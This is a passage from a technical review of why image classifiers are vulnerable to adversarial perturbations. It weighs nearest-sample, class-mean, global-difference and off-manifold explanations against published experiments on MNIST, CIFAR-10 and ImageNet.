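We can't compare the distances of Yang and colleagues with the Euclidean lengths from the manifold experiments, because a difference of 0.212 in one pixel value guarantees a Euclidean distance of only 0.212, which is less than the average CIFAR-10 perturbation of 0.3. We can make a rough Euclidean comparison on MNIST. In the nearest-neighbour experiments of Wang and colleagues, a digit had to move 1.85 toward nearby target-class images before its label changed, while the perturbation for the network of Shamir and colleagues had to be 1.01. The halfway picture is therefore wrong by a factor of less than two on digits.

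Yang and colleagues used the separation to prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. If all images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can pick the class closest to the input, and no perturbation shorter than $r$ will change its answer for an image from the data. The proof assumes that the classifier can measure the distance to every possible image of a class. With a finite training set, the closest class can easily be the wrong one. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes how two classes can be well separated even though some images are closer to an image of the other class than to any other image of their own.

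The length of a perturbation depends on something about the data besides the distance between classes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that datasets with larger distances between classes generally gave more robust networks. But among versions of MNIST with the same distance between classes, networks trained on smoothed digits were less robust than the others.

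### Perturbations and principal components

Principal components offer another way to define on-manifold directions without an autoencoder. They are perpendicular directions in pixel space, sorted by how much the training images vary along each. Mouton's doctoral thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), used them to test where adversarial perturbations point. Mouton took three networks for each of four tasks (CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, SVHN and CINIC-10), computed short perturbations for 10,000 images per network, and split each perturbation into parts along the principal components.

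The components with the most variance, which together explain 70% of it, held only about 1% of the perturbation or less. The lowest components, which explain the last 1% of the variance, held between 40% and 80% in most cases. The middle group had the largest share per component. Mouton concludes that this counts against Goodfellow's remark about centroids, since a perturbation toward a class centroid should follow directions of high variance. (In a footnote, Mouton adds that perhaps nobody should take a single remark in a lecture too seriously.)

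These shares also need to be compared with chance. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions puts an equal share on every component on average, so 30 components would hold about 1% of it. A few dozen components may well explain 70% of the variance in small photographs, in which case the low share of the top group is about what chance would give. The high share of the lowest group may also reflect how many components it contains. But the number of components can't explain the middle group's higher share per component, which suggests that networks are most sensitive to directions in which images vary moderately.

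Mouton's shares are also based on sums of absolute values, which give more weight to many small components than squared lengths do. Suppose a perturbation has one component of size 10 and 1,000 components of size 0.1. The large component makes up 9% of the sum of absolute values but 91% of the squared length.

Whether the test is evidence about the class-mean account depends on which directions the means differ in. Elsewhere in the thesis, Mouton gives a counterexample in which two classes have means of 1 and -1 in the first coordinate, and all other coordinates contain noise with a standard deviation of 10. The means then differ along the direction of lowest variance, which is also the best adversarial direction. The class-mean account would be exactly right, even though the perturbation avoids every high-variance component.

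This can happen only if the class means are close together compared with the spread of the images. With ten classes of equal size, two class means that are $D$ apart contribute at least $D^2/20$ to the variance along the line between them. Class averages of photographs are blurry, and the highest-variance directions in photographs also tend to be smooth patterns, so the mean differences probably lie mostly among the top components. Mouton's reading is therefore probably right for CIFAR-10, but the thesis doesn't measure the mean differences, though doing so would be easy.

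A rough calculation can help assess the nearest-sample account. The difference between two randomly chosen images has on average 70% of its squared length on the top components, 29% on the middle ones and 1% on the lowest. Suppose a perturbation has 1%, 39% and 60% on the same groups, treating Mouton's shares as if they were squared lengths. The cosine between the two is then at most about 0.5, reached only if they point the same way within each group. The perturbation therefore can't point straight at a typical target-class image, but a cosine of 0.2 remains possible. The nearest image differs less from $x$ than a random one does, and the reduction is probably mostly in the top components, which would allow a higher cosine.

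When Mouton restricted the search for the boundary to the top few components, the changes became easy to see. Parts of CIFAR-10 images went black or changed colour, and a pair of trousers acquired the faint shape of a shoe. The distance to the boundary in these directions also predicted a network's accuracy on new images much better than the ordinary shortest distance did. This suggests that a network separates natural images along largely different directions from those that adversarial attacks use.

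### The region a network assigns to each class

Salvatore and colleagues (March 2026) attribute adversarial examples to what they call exponential misalignment. In their account, the region that a network confidently assigns to a class has far more dimensions than the natural images of that class, so it fills much of pixel space and comes close to every other image. If this is right, an attacker doesn't need to move an image toward any particular natural image of the target class.

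Their figure of about 3,060 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network is a participation ratio. To calculate it, they collected points from the region and computed the variances $\lambda_j$ along the principal components of these points:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 3,072 if the variance is the same in every direction. The searches began from noise with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, in every pixel value, which gives a participation ratio close to 3,072. If the network needs only a small change to classify each noise image as a cat, the final points keep almost the same variances. The measured variances for standard networks do cluster around 0.1. The ratio of 3,060 is therefore mainly evidence that the region is close to almost any noise image, and weaker evidence about the region's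 shape.

This also affects their main test, in which they found across 18 networks that regions with fewer dimensions were further from random noise. A search that ends close to its starting point produces both a short distance and a high participation ratio, so the two measurements were not independent. The correlation with robustness is more informative, because they measured robustness with separate attacks on real images. Networks that withstood more attacks had regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 in the most robust ones.

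High dimension alone doesn't bring a region close to everything. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues treat the region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in $D$-dimensional space and derive the expected squared distance from a random point:

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0, \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right)^2$$

Here $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With $D = 3{,}072$ and a radius of 1, an ellipsoid with 20 dimensions is about 22.6 units away, and one with all 3,072 is still 21.6 away. To be much closer, the region must also be large, and the participation ratio doesn't measure size separately from the starting noise. The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because the set of all inputs that people would call cats has full dimension too. People would still recognise a cat photograph with a little noise added to every pixel.

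The distances do bear on the nearest-sample account. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the searches for the "truck" region from natural images of other classes and found slightly shorter distances than from noise, with the same ranking of networks. A noise image has no meaningful neighbours among photographs of trucks, yet a standard network's truck region is close to it. This would not happen if the boundary lay halfway between images of different classes.

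It is harder to say whether the results favour the global-difference account. They fit its broad idea that adversarial examples come from the network's behaviour across all of pixel space, but they also fit the off-manifold account. An experiment with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, suggests that the region's dimension has little to do with the class distributions. For descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the region had more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, and for a string of random letters it was just as large. No set of training images corresponds to the random letters, so a difference between class distributions cannot explain the size of their region.

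Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of each CIFAR-10 region with those of natural images, but did not measure the direction of perturbations. In standard networks, the two sets of directions agreed about as well as chance would predict. But if the variance is nearly equal in all directions, chance in the sampling largely determines which ones rank highest, so we would expect this result whatever the shape of the region.

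In the most robust networks, the agreement was slightly better than chance, and a few searches that began from noise ended in recognisable images. These were horses, dogs and deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. The dimpled manifold model may explain this. Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the distance to the boundary grows off the manifold but hardly changes along it. The gradient then has a larger on-manifold part, so a perturbation that follows it looks more like the target class.

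## Projecting images onto the boundary again and again

In *Meet You Halfway*, BenShmuel supports the global-difference account with a formula, an experiment and a proof. But taken literally, the formula favors a boundary much like the one in the nearest-sample account, which BenShmuel rejects. The experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts.

### The global-difference value

The projection of an image $x$ is the point on the decision boundary nearest to $x$. The projection vector $p_f(x)$ runs from $x$ to that point, so it is the shortest adversarial perturbation for the classifier $f$. BenShmuel considers only two classes and assumes that each image has a single nearest boundary point.

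The idea is that a network learns the properties in which the classes differ and ignores those they share, such as similar backgrounds. Moving every training image onto the boundary should remove the differences the network relied on. No other classifier should then be able to separate the moved images by using the same directions again. For $s$ training images $x_i$ with projections $x_i'$, BenShmuel defines the global-difference value as

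$$\phi(f) = s - \max_g \sum_{i=1}^{s} \alpha_i \quad \text{where} \quad p_g(x_i') = \alpha_i\, p_f(x_i), \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

Here $g$ can be any classifier that labels all the projected images correctly. The number $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of the original step that would take $x_i'$ to the boundary of $g$ in the same direction. If every $\alpha_i$ is 1 for some $g$, the first projection removed nothing and $\phi$ is 0. If no classifier can separate the projected images, BenShmuel sets every $\alpha_i$ to 0, so $\phi$ is $s$.

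BenShmuel claims that training leads to a classifier with the highest possible $\phi$. Among these classifiers, it leads to the one with the largest product of distances between the training images and the boundary, as far as the architecture allows. (The paper is inconsistent about the sign. Its definition and its main figure favor a high $\phi$, but the section on generalization and the appendix favor a low one.)

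### Four points in the plane

We place two red points at $(0, 1)$ and $(2w, 1)$ and two blue points at $(w, -1)$ and $(3w, -1)$. The colors alternate from left to right with a horizontal spacing of $w$, and both red points are higher than both blue ones. To separate the classes by a global difference, we would use height, and the boundary would be the horizontal axis.

Each point then projects straight onto the axis, one unit away. To reuse these directions, a second boundary must pass below the projected red points and above the projected blue ones. It has to cross the axis between each pair of neighbors, so their two values of $\alpha$ add up to at most $w$. For $w$ up to 2, this gives $\phi = 4 - 2w$. When the points are close together, with $w = 0.1$, the flat boundary has a $\phi$ of 3.8 out of 4. With $w = 3$, a wavy second boundary can stay one unit from every projected point, so the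 flat boundary has a $\phi$ of 0.

Suppose the first boundary is wavy and passes halfway between each red point and its blue neighbors. A red point and a blue neighbor then project onto the same midpoint. No classifier can give that midpoint two labels, so $\phi$ is 4. For $w = 3$, this boundary is 1.8 units from every point, while the flat one is 1 unit away. The wavy boundary is therefore better by both of BenShmuel's criteria, and its shortest perturbations point at the nearest samples of the other class. The cosine between these perturbations and the vertical direction, which is the global difference, is only 0.55.

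The same happens with any training set if the classifier's score is continuous and its boundary can take any shape. For two samples of opposite classes, the distances to the boundary can't add up to more than the distance between the samples. To maximize the product, we have to increase each sample's distance until it and the distance of some sample of the other class add up to this limit. The nearest boundary point then lies on the line between the two samples. Under BenShmuel's formula, every adversarial direction on the training set would point exactly at a training image of the other class, though not always the closest one.

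An ordinary network trained on photographs would get a value of 0. Shamir and colleagues found that the average perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.3 units long. If every boundary distance is at most 0.3 and any two images are more than 1.2 apart, the projected images are more than 0.6 apart, which leaves room for a second boundary that repeats every step in full. Natural images are more than 1.2 apart, except for near-duplicates.

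BenShmuel assumes that a network's boundary doesn't bend sharply near the samples, but the formula places no such limit on $g$. A very strict limit doesn't work either. If $f$ and $g$ both had to be flat, $g$ would have to be parallel to $f$ to reuse its directions, so it couldn't separate points that all lie on $f$. Every flat classifier would then get the full value. What $\phi$ measures depends on how much $g$ may bend, which the paper doesn't specify.

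### Train, project and train again

The experiment doesn't calculate $\phi$. Instead, BenShmuel trains a randomly initialized network on a set of images, replaces every image with its projection, and trains a new network from scratch on the projected images. The architecture and settings stay the same, and the cycle repeats many times. After each round, BenShmuel measures the average distance from a sample to the closest sample of the other class:

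$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \min_{j:\, l_j \ne l_i} \|x_i - x_j\|$$

where $l_i$ is the label of sample $i$. The main experiments used three datasets, and an appendix repeats each with another pair of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Images | Network | Classes in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 and 5 | 400 | Fully connected, four hidden layers | 0 and 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Airplane and automobile | 200 | Three convolutional layers | Cat and dog |
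| ImageNet | Goldfish and white shark | 100 | ResNet-18 | Hen and goose |

BenShmuel reports that the distance fell consistently on all three datasets and that the largest reductions came in early rounds, apart from some individual exceptions. The paper shows the results as graphs and has no table of values.

It is unclear when BenShmuel stopped training each network. The stated rule is that accuracy reached 90% "and all the samples are correctly classified", but these are different conditions, and BenShmuel mentions only the 90% in the list of limitations. The pseudocode doesn't include a method for finding the projection. Paiton and colleagues note that finding the nearest boundary point exactly is infeasible for deep networks, so the projections must be approximate. BenShmuel considers error bars unnecessary because every round starts with a new random network, but the rounds of a run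 aren't independent, because each uses the images produced by all the earlier ones.

### Why the distance falls

The measure is itself a distance to the nearest sample, so moving each image toward its nearest opposite-class sample would lower it too. To see how closely the moves have to follow that direction, suppose that $x$ and its nearest opposite sample $z$ are $D$ apart and that both move a much shorter distance $r$. Let $c_x$ be the cosine between the move of $x$ and the direction from $x$ to $z$, and $c_z$ the same for $z$ toward $x$. The distance between them then falls by approximately

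$$r(c_x + c_z) - \frac{\|p_f(x) - p_f(z)\|^2}{2D}$$

The last term is at most $2r^2/D$, so the distance falls whenever the average of the two cosines is above $r/D$. With $r = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, an average above 0.03 would be enough.

The fall in distance makes random moves unlikely, because two random moves slightly increase the distance on average. But moves along the line between the class means would also reduce it. In the example of two round clouds in 3,072 dimensions, projecting onto the best boundary removes only the coordinate along that line and reduces the typical distance between opposite samples from 78.5 to 78.4. If every sample instead moved halfway to its nearest opposite sample, the distance would fall by about half or more in the first round.

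The size of the first fall, compared with the length of the moves, would therefore give a rough estimate of the average cosine with the nearest-sample direction. BenShmuel came close to measuring this but didn't report the lengths of the moves. The paper also reports no cosine with any candidate direction and has no control in which the images move randomly or along the class means.

The off-manifold account can also explain the fall in distance. If perturbations were exactly perpendicular to a flat sheet of images and moved the two classes to opposite sides, the distance would grow slightly. But in Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, 3.2% of the perturbations' squared length lay within the approximated manifold. If that part pointed toward the other class, it would give a cosine of up to 0.18, which is more than enough to explain the fall.

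The measure would probably fall even if the labels were meaningless. With only 100 ImageNet images in 150,528 dimensions, a flat boundary could split them into almost any two groups. Projecting onto a flat boundary never increases the distance between two points, and it reduces the distance between points on opposite sides. A linear classifier would therefore lower the measure in the first round even with random labels. Networks have curved boundaries, so BenShmuel would have needed to repeat the experiment with shuffled labels to find out whether they also lower it.

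BenShmuel interprets the larger early reductions as a sign that training uses the largest class difference first. However, a distance can't fall below zero, so the reductions have to shrink eventually. If every round removed a tenth of the remaining distance, a distance of 10 would fall by 1, then by 0.9, then by 0.81. Every network after the first also learns from images already moved to a previous boundary instead of natural images.

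### The uniqueness proof

BenShmuel also uses the framework to explain why perturbations transfer between networks. If a natural dataset has only one best boundary, networks with different architectures should all end up near it. BenShmuel cites Tramèr and colleagues for the claim that similar boundaries make perturbations transfer. In the appendix, BenShmuel tries to prove part of the claim that the best boundary is unique, by considering two best classifiers, $f$ and $g$, whose projection vectors are perpendicular for every training image. According to Claim 1, such a pair can exist only for a "symmetrical" dataset, in which images can have several equally near boundary points. BenShmuel assumes that natural datasets are not symmetrical.

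The proof constructs a third classifier $h$ that projects each image along the average of the two vectors, $\frac{1}{2}(p_f(x_i) + p_g(x_i))$. Claim 2 states that $h$ has a larger product of distances than $f$ and $g$, which would contradict the assumption that they are the best. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the lengths of the two vectors for image $i$. Claim 2 expands the product as if their average had length $\frac{1}{2}(a_i + b_i)$, but this is true only if the vectors point in the same direction. For perpendicular vectors, the length is

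$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{a_i^2 + b_i^2}$$

If both vectors have length $a$, their average has length $a/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71a$. With 100 images, the product for $h$ would be $2^{50}$ times smaller than the product for $f$, not larger. The claim could hold as stated only if the two lengths typically differed by a factor of more than about 3.7.

BenShmuel remarks that a factor larger than $\frac{1}{2}$ could be used in order to give $h$ the right global-difference value. A larger factor can also repair the error in the lengths if we choose it separately for each image. We stretch each averaged vector to length $\frac{1}{2}(a_i + b_i)$, which takes a factor of 0.71 if the lengths are equal and closer to 0.5 if they are very different. The algebra of Claim 2 is then correct. The stretched vectors still fit between samples of opposite classes, because an earlier step of the proof shows that their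 lengths add up to less than the distance between the samples. If $a_i = b_i$ for every image, the products are equal, but the paper covers this case with a separate argument that there is then room to lengthen one of the vectors of $f$ itself.

Rescaling doesn't fix the other gaps. For $h$ to exist, the new boundary point of one image must not be too close to another image of the same class, but the proof covers only pairs of opposite classes. The paper also asserts, without showing it, that $h$ can reach the best global-difference value. A real network might also be unable to represent $h$.

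A simpler proof works if boundaries can bend freely. Given the limits on the distances between opposite samples and the boundary, only one set of distances has the largest product. So for each image, every best classifier must have a nearest boundary point at the same place on the line to an opposite sample. If that nearest point is unique, $f$ and $g$ have the same projection vector, so the vectors can't be perpendicular. But the projection vectors in this proof point at individual training images, and networks trained on photographs have boundaries far closer to the images than the boundary in the proof.

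Many datasets are also symmetrical in BenShmuel's sense. If two red points and one blue point form a triangle, the best boundary is equally close to the blue point in two directions. Whenever the classes differ in size, some sample has such a tie, except in special arrangements.

We would learn little about transfer even from a complete proof of Claim 1, because the claim rules out only vectors that are exactly perpendicular for every training image. Two networks whose perturbations had a cosine of 0.01 would still satisfy it. Ties and near-ties for the nearest boundary point also matter in practice. For the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues tested, even the fiftieth perturbation in a sequence of perpendicular ones was barely noticeable. Two networks with similar boundaries could therefore have very different nearest points.

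### Changing the training data

A better way to test what sets the adversarial direction is to change the training data in a known way and then measure the distance to the boundary in different directions. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, began with artificial data in 100 dimensions. The classes differed along one direction, and the other 99 contained only noise. In a network with ten hidden layers, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the perturbation had to be perpendicular to it.

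If the boundary is roughly flat near the samples, these distances imply a cosine of about 0.98 between the shortest perturbation and the informative direction, which is also the direction between the class means. The boundary is 2.5 units away, which suggests that the classes are 5 units apart. If so, the direction to the nearest of 5,000 opposite samples would have a cosine of only about 0.4 with the informative direction. The class-mean account fits much better here than the nearest-sample account, but the global-difference account makes the same prediction as the class-mean account because the classes differ only along the informative direction.

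Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the distance from real images to the boundary separately for coarse patterns (low spatial frequencies) and fine patterns (high ones). On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in the coarse directions and far in the fine ones. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, the boundary was close in the high-frequency directions instead, though the distances did not reverse exactly.

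This is good evidence that the data influence the direction. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether data geometry or network architecture is mainly responsible for adversarial examples, but architecture alone can't explain the result of the swap. However, all the accounts based on training data predict that result. The swap preserves the distances between images, so each image keeps its neighbors, and the directions to neighbors and between class means change in the same way as the images do.

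CIFAR-10 is more useful for comparing the accounts. The original network's distance to the boundary was fairly similar at all frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then removed the high frequencies from the training images and trained a new network, which still reached 89.67% accuracy. Its boundary was much further away in the high-frequency directions, so the original network must have used class information in the high frequencies.

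Fine patterns usually contribute little to the distance between two photographs, so the directions to neighbors should consist mostly of coarse patterns, as should the differences between the blurry class means. The network's sensitivity to fine patterns therefore fits neither simple account well, but it fits the global-difference account better, because a small difference can reliably distinguish the classes even if it hardly affects distances.

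### The missing cosine

No published work, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to report the cosine between adversarial perturbations and either the directions to the nearest target-class images or the directions between class means for ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Mouton came closest by measuring how perturbations are distributed over the principal components, which gives only a rough upper limit on such a cosine. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) compared distances rather than directions, and found that adversarial examples are much closer to their original image than to any other training or test image.

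Two papers report cosines between perturbations on ImageNet, not between perturbations and neighboring images. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested a gradient-free attack on a ResNet-50 with 100 images. Without a chosen target class, the attack's perturbations had an average cosine of 0.174 with those of a targeted attack. When the attack fixed a target class after about seven steps, the average rose to 0.865. A cosine between perturbations and neighboring images could therefore also depend heavily on the attack.

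*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) compared different attacks on the same image after averaging out the noise in their perturbations. Within the outline of the object, the average cosine similarity between attacks' perturbations was 0.43 to 0.64. The paper attributes this to masking, where the perturbations reduce the contrast of important features in the original image.

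Masking could also make the nearest-sample account look better than it is. The direction from $x$ to any other image $z$ is $z - x$, which includes $-x$. Suppose that $x$ and $z$ are perpendicular and equally long after we subtract the average image from every image. A perturbation that has a cosine of 0.2 with $-x$ and 0 with $z$ would then have a cosine of 0.14 with $z - x$. The same would hold for every such $z$, even one that is far from $x$ or outside the target class. A useful measurement would need to compare the nearest target-class images with random images from the target class and from other classes.

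*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) derives the direction from a network's weights. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature vectors overlap. In the paper's artificial setting, the best perturbation from class $j$ to class $k$ follows $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, where $W_e$ is the matrix that encodes the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the class vectors. As in a linear classifier, the direction doesn't depend on the individual input. But the weights are learned, and we can't tell from the formula alone whether they reflect class means or something else about the data.

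Nearest neighbors have some influence on how a network labels images far from its training data. In *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) left one class out of training and checked how often the network gave images of that class the same label as their nearest training image. On CIFAR-10, the labels matched 24% of the time for a standard network, compared with about 11% if its labels were spread evenly over the nine remaining classes. For networks trained to be robust, they matched 34% to 37% of the time.

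However, these images were much further from their nearest training images than adversarial examples usually are. The agreement could also come from properties shared by whole classes, such as blue backgrounds. The agreement shows that pixel-space neighbors help predict how a network classifies an image, but not that they set the direction of the shortest perturbation.

Class means take over when the training images are almost unrecognizable. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, replaced random pixels with noise in MNIST and two similar datasets. With about 90% of the pixels replaced, the networks' accuracy on clean images was close to that of a classifier that picks the nearest class mean. For very wide networks, they derived that the part of each class's score that depends on the class is

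$$\text{constant} \times x \cdot (\mu_i - \mu)$$

plus a random term, where $\mu_i$ is the mean of class $i$ and $\mu$ the mean of all training images. The gradient of the difference between two scores then follows the difference between the class means, apart from the random term. The class-mean account should therefore be nearly correct for such networks, although Tahmassebpur and colleagues compared scores and accuracy, not perturbations. The derivation requires heavy noise, so it doesn't apply to networks trained on clean photographs.

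## Perturbations shared across images and training sets

Without measuring a cosine, we can still test the accounts by changing either the training images or the attacked image and checking whether the same perturbation works. The nearest-sample account predicts a new direction in both cases, unlike the accounts based on whole classes.

Changing the attacked image tests the nearest-sample account more severely than changing the training set. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the target-class images nearest to $x$ in two training sets with no images in common. In high dimensions, images tend to be about equally far apart, so $x$, $z$ and $z'$ form a roughly equilateral triangle. The arrows from $x$ to $z$ and from $x$ to $z'$ therefore meet at about 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5. Two attacked images and their two different nearest neighbours instead form a roughly regular tetrahedron. The arrows from each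 image to its neighbour lie along opposite edges, so they are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine near 0.

### Networks with no training image in common

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, divided the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves A and B. They trained two networks on half A, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and the other with 123 and 456, and a third on half B with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units. Each network misclassified about 2% of the test digits. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation of every test digit that changed the network's answer, then tested the other two networks on the perturbed digits.

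They measured each perturbation's size as the root mean square change per pixel. The smallest perturbations averaged about 0.06, a Euclidean length of 1.7. They also scaled each perturbation up to 0.1, a length of 2.8.

| Perturbations made for | Tested on | Errors at the smallest size | Errors when stretched to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100, half A | 123-456, half A | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456, half A | 100-100, half A | 6.25% | 96% |
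| 100-100, half A | 100-100, half B | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123-456, half A | 100-100, half B | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100, half B | 100-100, half A | 8.2% | 27% |
| 100-100, half B | 123-456, half A | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | All three | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The smallest perturbations only just cross the boundary of the network they were made for, so they fail on any network whose boundary is slightly further away. The stretched perturbations are better evidence about direction. If a network's boundary is flat and 0.06 away, a perturbation of size 0.1 crosses it when its cosine with the shortest direction to the boundary is above 0.6. Nearly all perturbations met this condition when the networks shared a training half, and 22% to 50% met it when they did not. The cosine across halves was therefore probably around 0.6 or somewhat lower for a typical digit, compared with a chance level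 of 0.036.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not just due to overfitting to one model or one selection of training images. But the table suggests that the selection matters a lot. The stretched perturbations were hardly affected by a change in layer sizes, but failed on at least half of the digits when the training half changed. The class-mean account doesn't predict this, because the mean of 3,000 images of a digit is almost the same in both halves. The nearest-sample account predicts a cosine of 0.5 or a little more, which is closer to the estimate.

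This is not strong evidence for the nearest-sample account, though. All three networks classified their own training half without error. In a linear SVM fitted that closely, the images at the margin set the direction, and those images also differ between halves. The experiment also had only one network per setting, so no two networks shared both a design and a training half.

Another of their tests suggests that the class means partly set the direction of perturbations. Perturbations computed on a linear classifier with an extremely strong weight penalty had a size of 0.14, or a length of 3.9. They made two networks with hidden layers misclassify 48% and 47% of digits, while random noise twice as large caused at most 5% errors. A penalty this strong should make the classifier's weights roughly follow the difference between the class means, and the error rates are similar to those from the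 class-mean shift of Tramèr and colleagues.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the transfer of adversarial examples between training sets to the linear behaviour of networks. Two nearly linear classifiers trained on different samples of the same classes should learn similar weights and therefore share adversarial directions. This explains why the class matters more than the sample, but not which property of the class the weights reflect.

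Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images. They adjusted a random CIFAR-10 image until it produced the same activations as another image, $x$, in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network, then gave it the label of $x$. An ordinary network trained on such images classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could add perturbations of length 0.25. With ordinary training on the original images, the corresponding accuracies were 95.3% and 4.5%.

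As a control, a network was trained on images built with an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one, and its accuracy under attack was only 0.8%. The training images can therefore make a network more or less vulnerable even when the training method stays the same. However, the experiment measured only the distance to the boundary, not the direction.

### One vector for most photographs

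*Universal adversarial perturbations* describes a method for making one vector that changes a network's labels for many images. The method goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current vector doesn't change an image's label, the method adds the shortest extra step that does. It scales the vector back whenever it exceeds the size limit, and repeats the pass through the images until the vector changes the labels of enough of them.

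The main experiment used 10,000 ImageNet training images and six networks. The vector's Euclidean length was limited to 2,000 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, about 4% of the length of an average image. It changed the labels of 82% to 90% of the 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. When the limit was instead a change of 10 to each pixel value, the vector changed 78% to 94% of the labels. For GoogLeNet, even a vector built from 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, changed more than 30% of the labels. The vector made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks.

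The universal vectors are very long compared with ordinary perturbations, so these rates are weaker evidence against the nearest-sample account than they seem. An estimate in the same paper implies that the shortest perturbation for a single image was about 50 units long. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, measured an average of 64 on a similar network. The universal vector was therefore 30 to 40 times as long as a single-image perturbation.

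If the boundary near an image is flat, a vector 30 to 40 times as long as the image's shortest perturbation crosses it once the cosine between the two exceeds about 0.03. That is about ten times the chance level for ImageNet, but at that cosine only 0.1% of the perturbation's squared length lies along the vector. One vector could therefore fool the network on most images even if the other 99.9% of each perturbation's squared length were specific to its image. Real boundaries are curved, so the true cosines may differ.

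The nearest-sample account could produce this much agreement. In the two round clouds, for example, the arrows to the nearest target samples all shared a small component along the line between the class means (a cosine of 0.05), even though each arrow could point to a different sample. Universal vectors rule out only a strict version of the account, in which the directions for different images have nothing in common.

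The paper also measured more directly how much the directions of individual perturbations have in common. For the network CaffeNet, it scaled the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many validation images to length 1 and made these the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix indicate how strongly the perturbations concentrate along each of a series of perpendicular directions. For a two-class linear classifier, only one singular value would be above zero. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, whereas those of random vectors fall slowly.

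To test whether this concentration mattered, the researchers took the 100 strongest directions and drew a random combination of them with length 2,000. Adding this vector changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images. An unrestricted random vector of the same length changed 10%, and the universal vector changed 85%.

However, random vectors are a weak control, because every account based on the data predicts some concentration in a few directions. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so all differences between class means lie in at most 999 of its 150,528 dimensions. Differences between individual photographs are also mostly coarse patterns, so a matrix of vectors from images to their nearest neighbours should have quickly falling singular values too. A better control would combine such vectors at random and scale the result to length 2,000. Changing far fewer than 38% of labels would count against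 the nearest-sample account.

Universal perturbations also don't share a single direction. Five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, computed from the same images in different orders, had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.1. This is compatible with a class-mean account, because there are many differences between the means of 1,000 classes.

The shifted images' labels are more informative. For GoogLeNet, a universal vector moved most images into a few dominant classes, and the paper suggests that these classes occupy large regions of pixel space. A linear classifier would behave in much the same way, because adding a fixed vector changes a given class's score by the same amount for every image, so images would often be assigned to the class whose score rises most. If the vector moved each image toward its own nearest neighbours in other classes, we would expect a much wider mix of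 labels.

### Directions tied to a class

Jetley and colleagues searched for directions that belong to one class. For each class, they moved images of other classes to that class's boundary and averaged the curvature of the boundary at those points. They then moved images along the directions in which the boundary curved most and recorded the class scores.

One "frog" direction for a CIFAR-10 network looks like a faint pattern of diamond-shaped stripes. Adding enough of this pattern made the network classify images as frogs almost regardless of what they showed. It classified a mildly striped deer as a frog. As the amount of the pattern changed, the frog score followed nearly the same curve for most images, only shifted up or down. Moving images of frogs along another direction made the network stop classifying them as frogs.

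Subtracting the stripes also led to "frog". This is hard to explain with either simple account, because if adding a vector moves an image toward the average frog, or toward a particular frog, subtracting it should move the image away. The symmetry would make sense if frog photographs contain more of this texture than other photographs, since subtracting stripes only swaps their light and dark bands. Frog images would then vary more along this direction than other images, even if the class averages were the same. BenShmuel's global-difference account covers this kind of difference, but the class-mean account does not.

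But the search selects for strong curvature, which is likely to produce a symmetric response, so the directions it found are not necessarily those of the shortest perturbations. Jetley and colleagues found that several kinds of adversarial perturbation had much of their length within the span of the strongly curved directions, so the perturbations and these directions are at least related.

Networks also use these directions to classify unmodified images. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the parts of each image along a small number of strongly curved directions, the networks often retained much of their accuracy. Keeping the same number of flat directions preserved far less accuracy. The pattern was the same when they used the singular vectors of the shortest perturbations instead of measuring curvature.

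This is a problem for a strict off-manifold account. If natural images did not vary along the adversarial directions, an image's components along those directions would contain no information about its class. A weaker version, in which images vary only slightly along those directions, remains possible because a network can amplify small variations.

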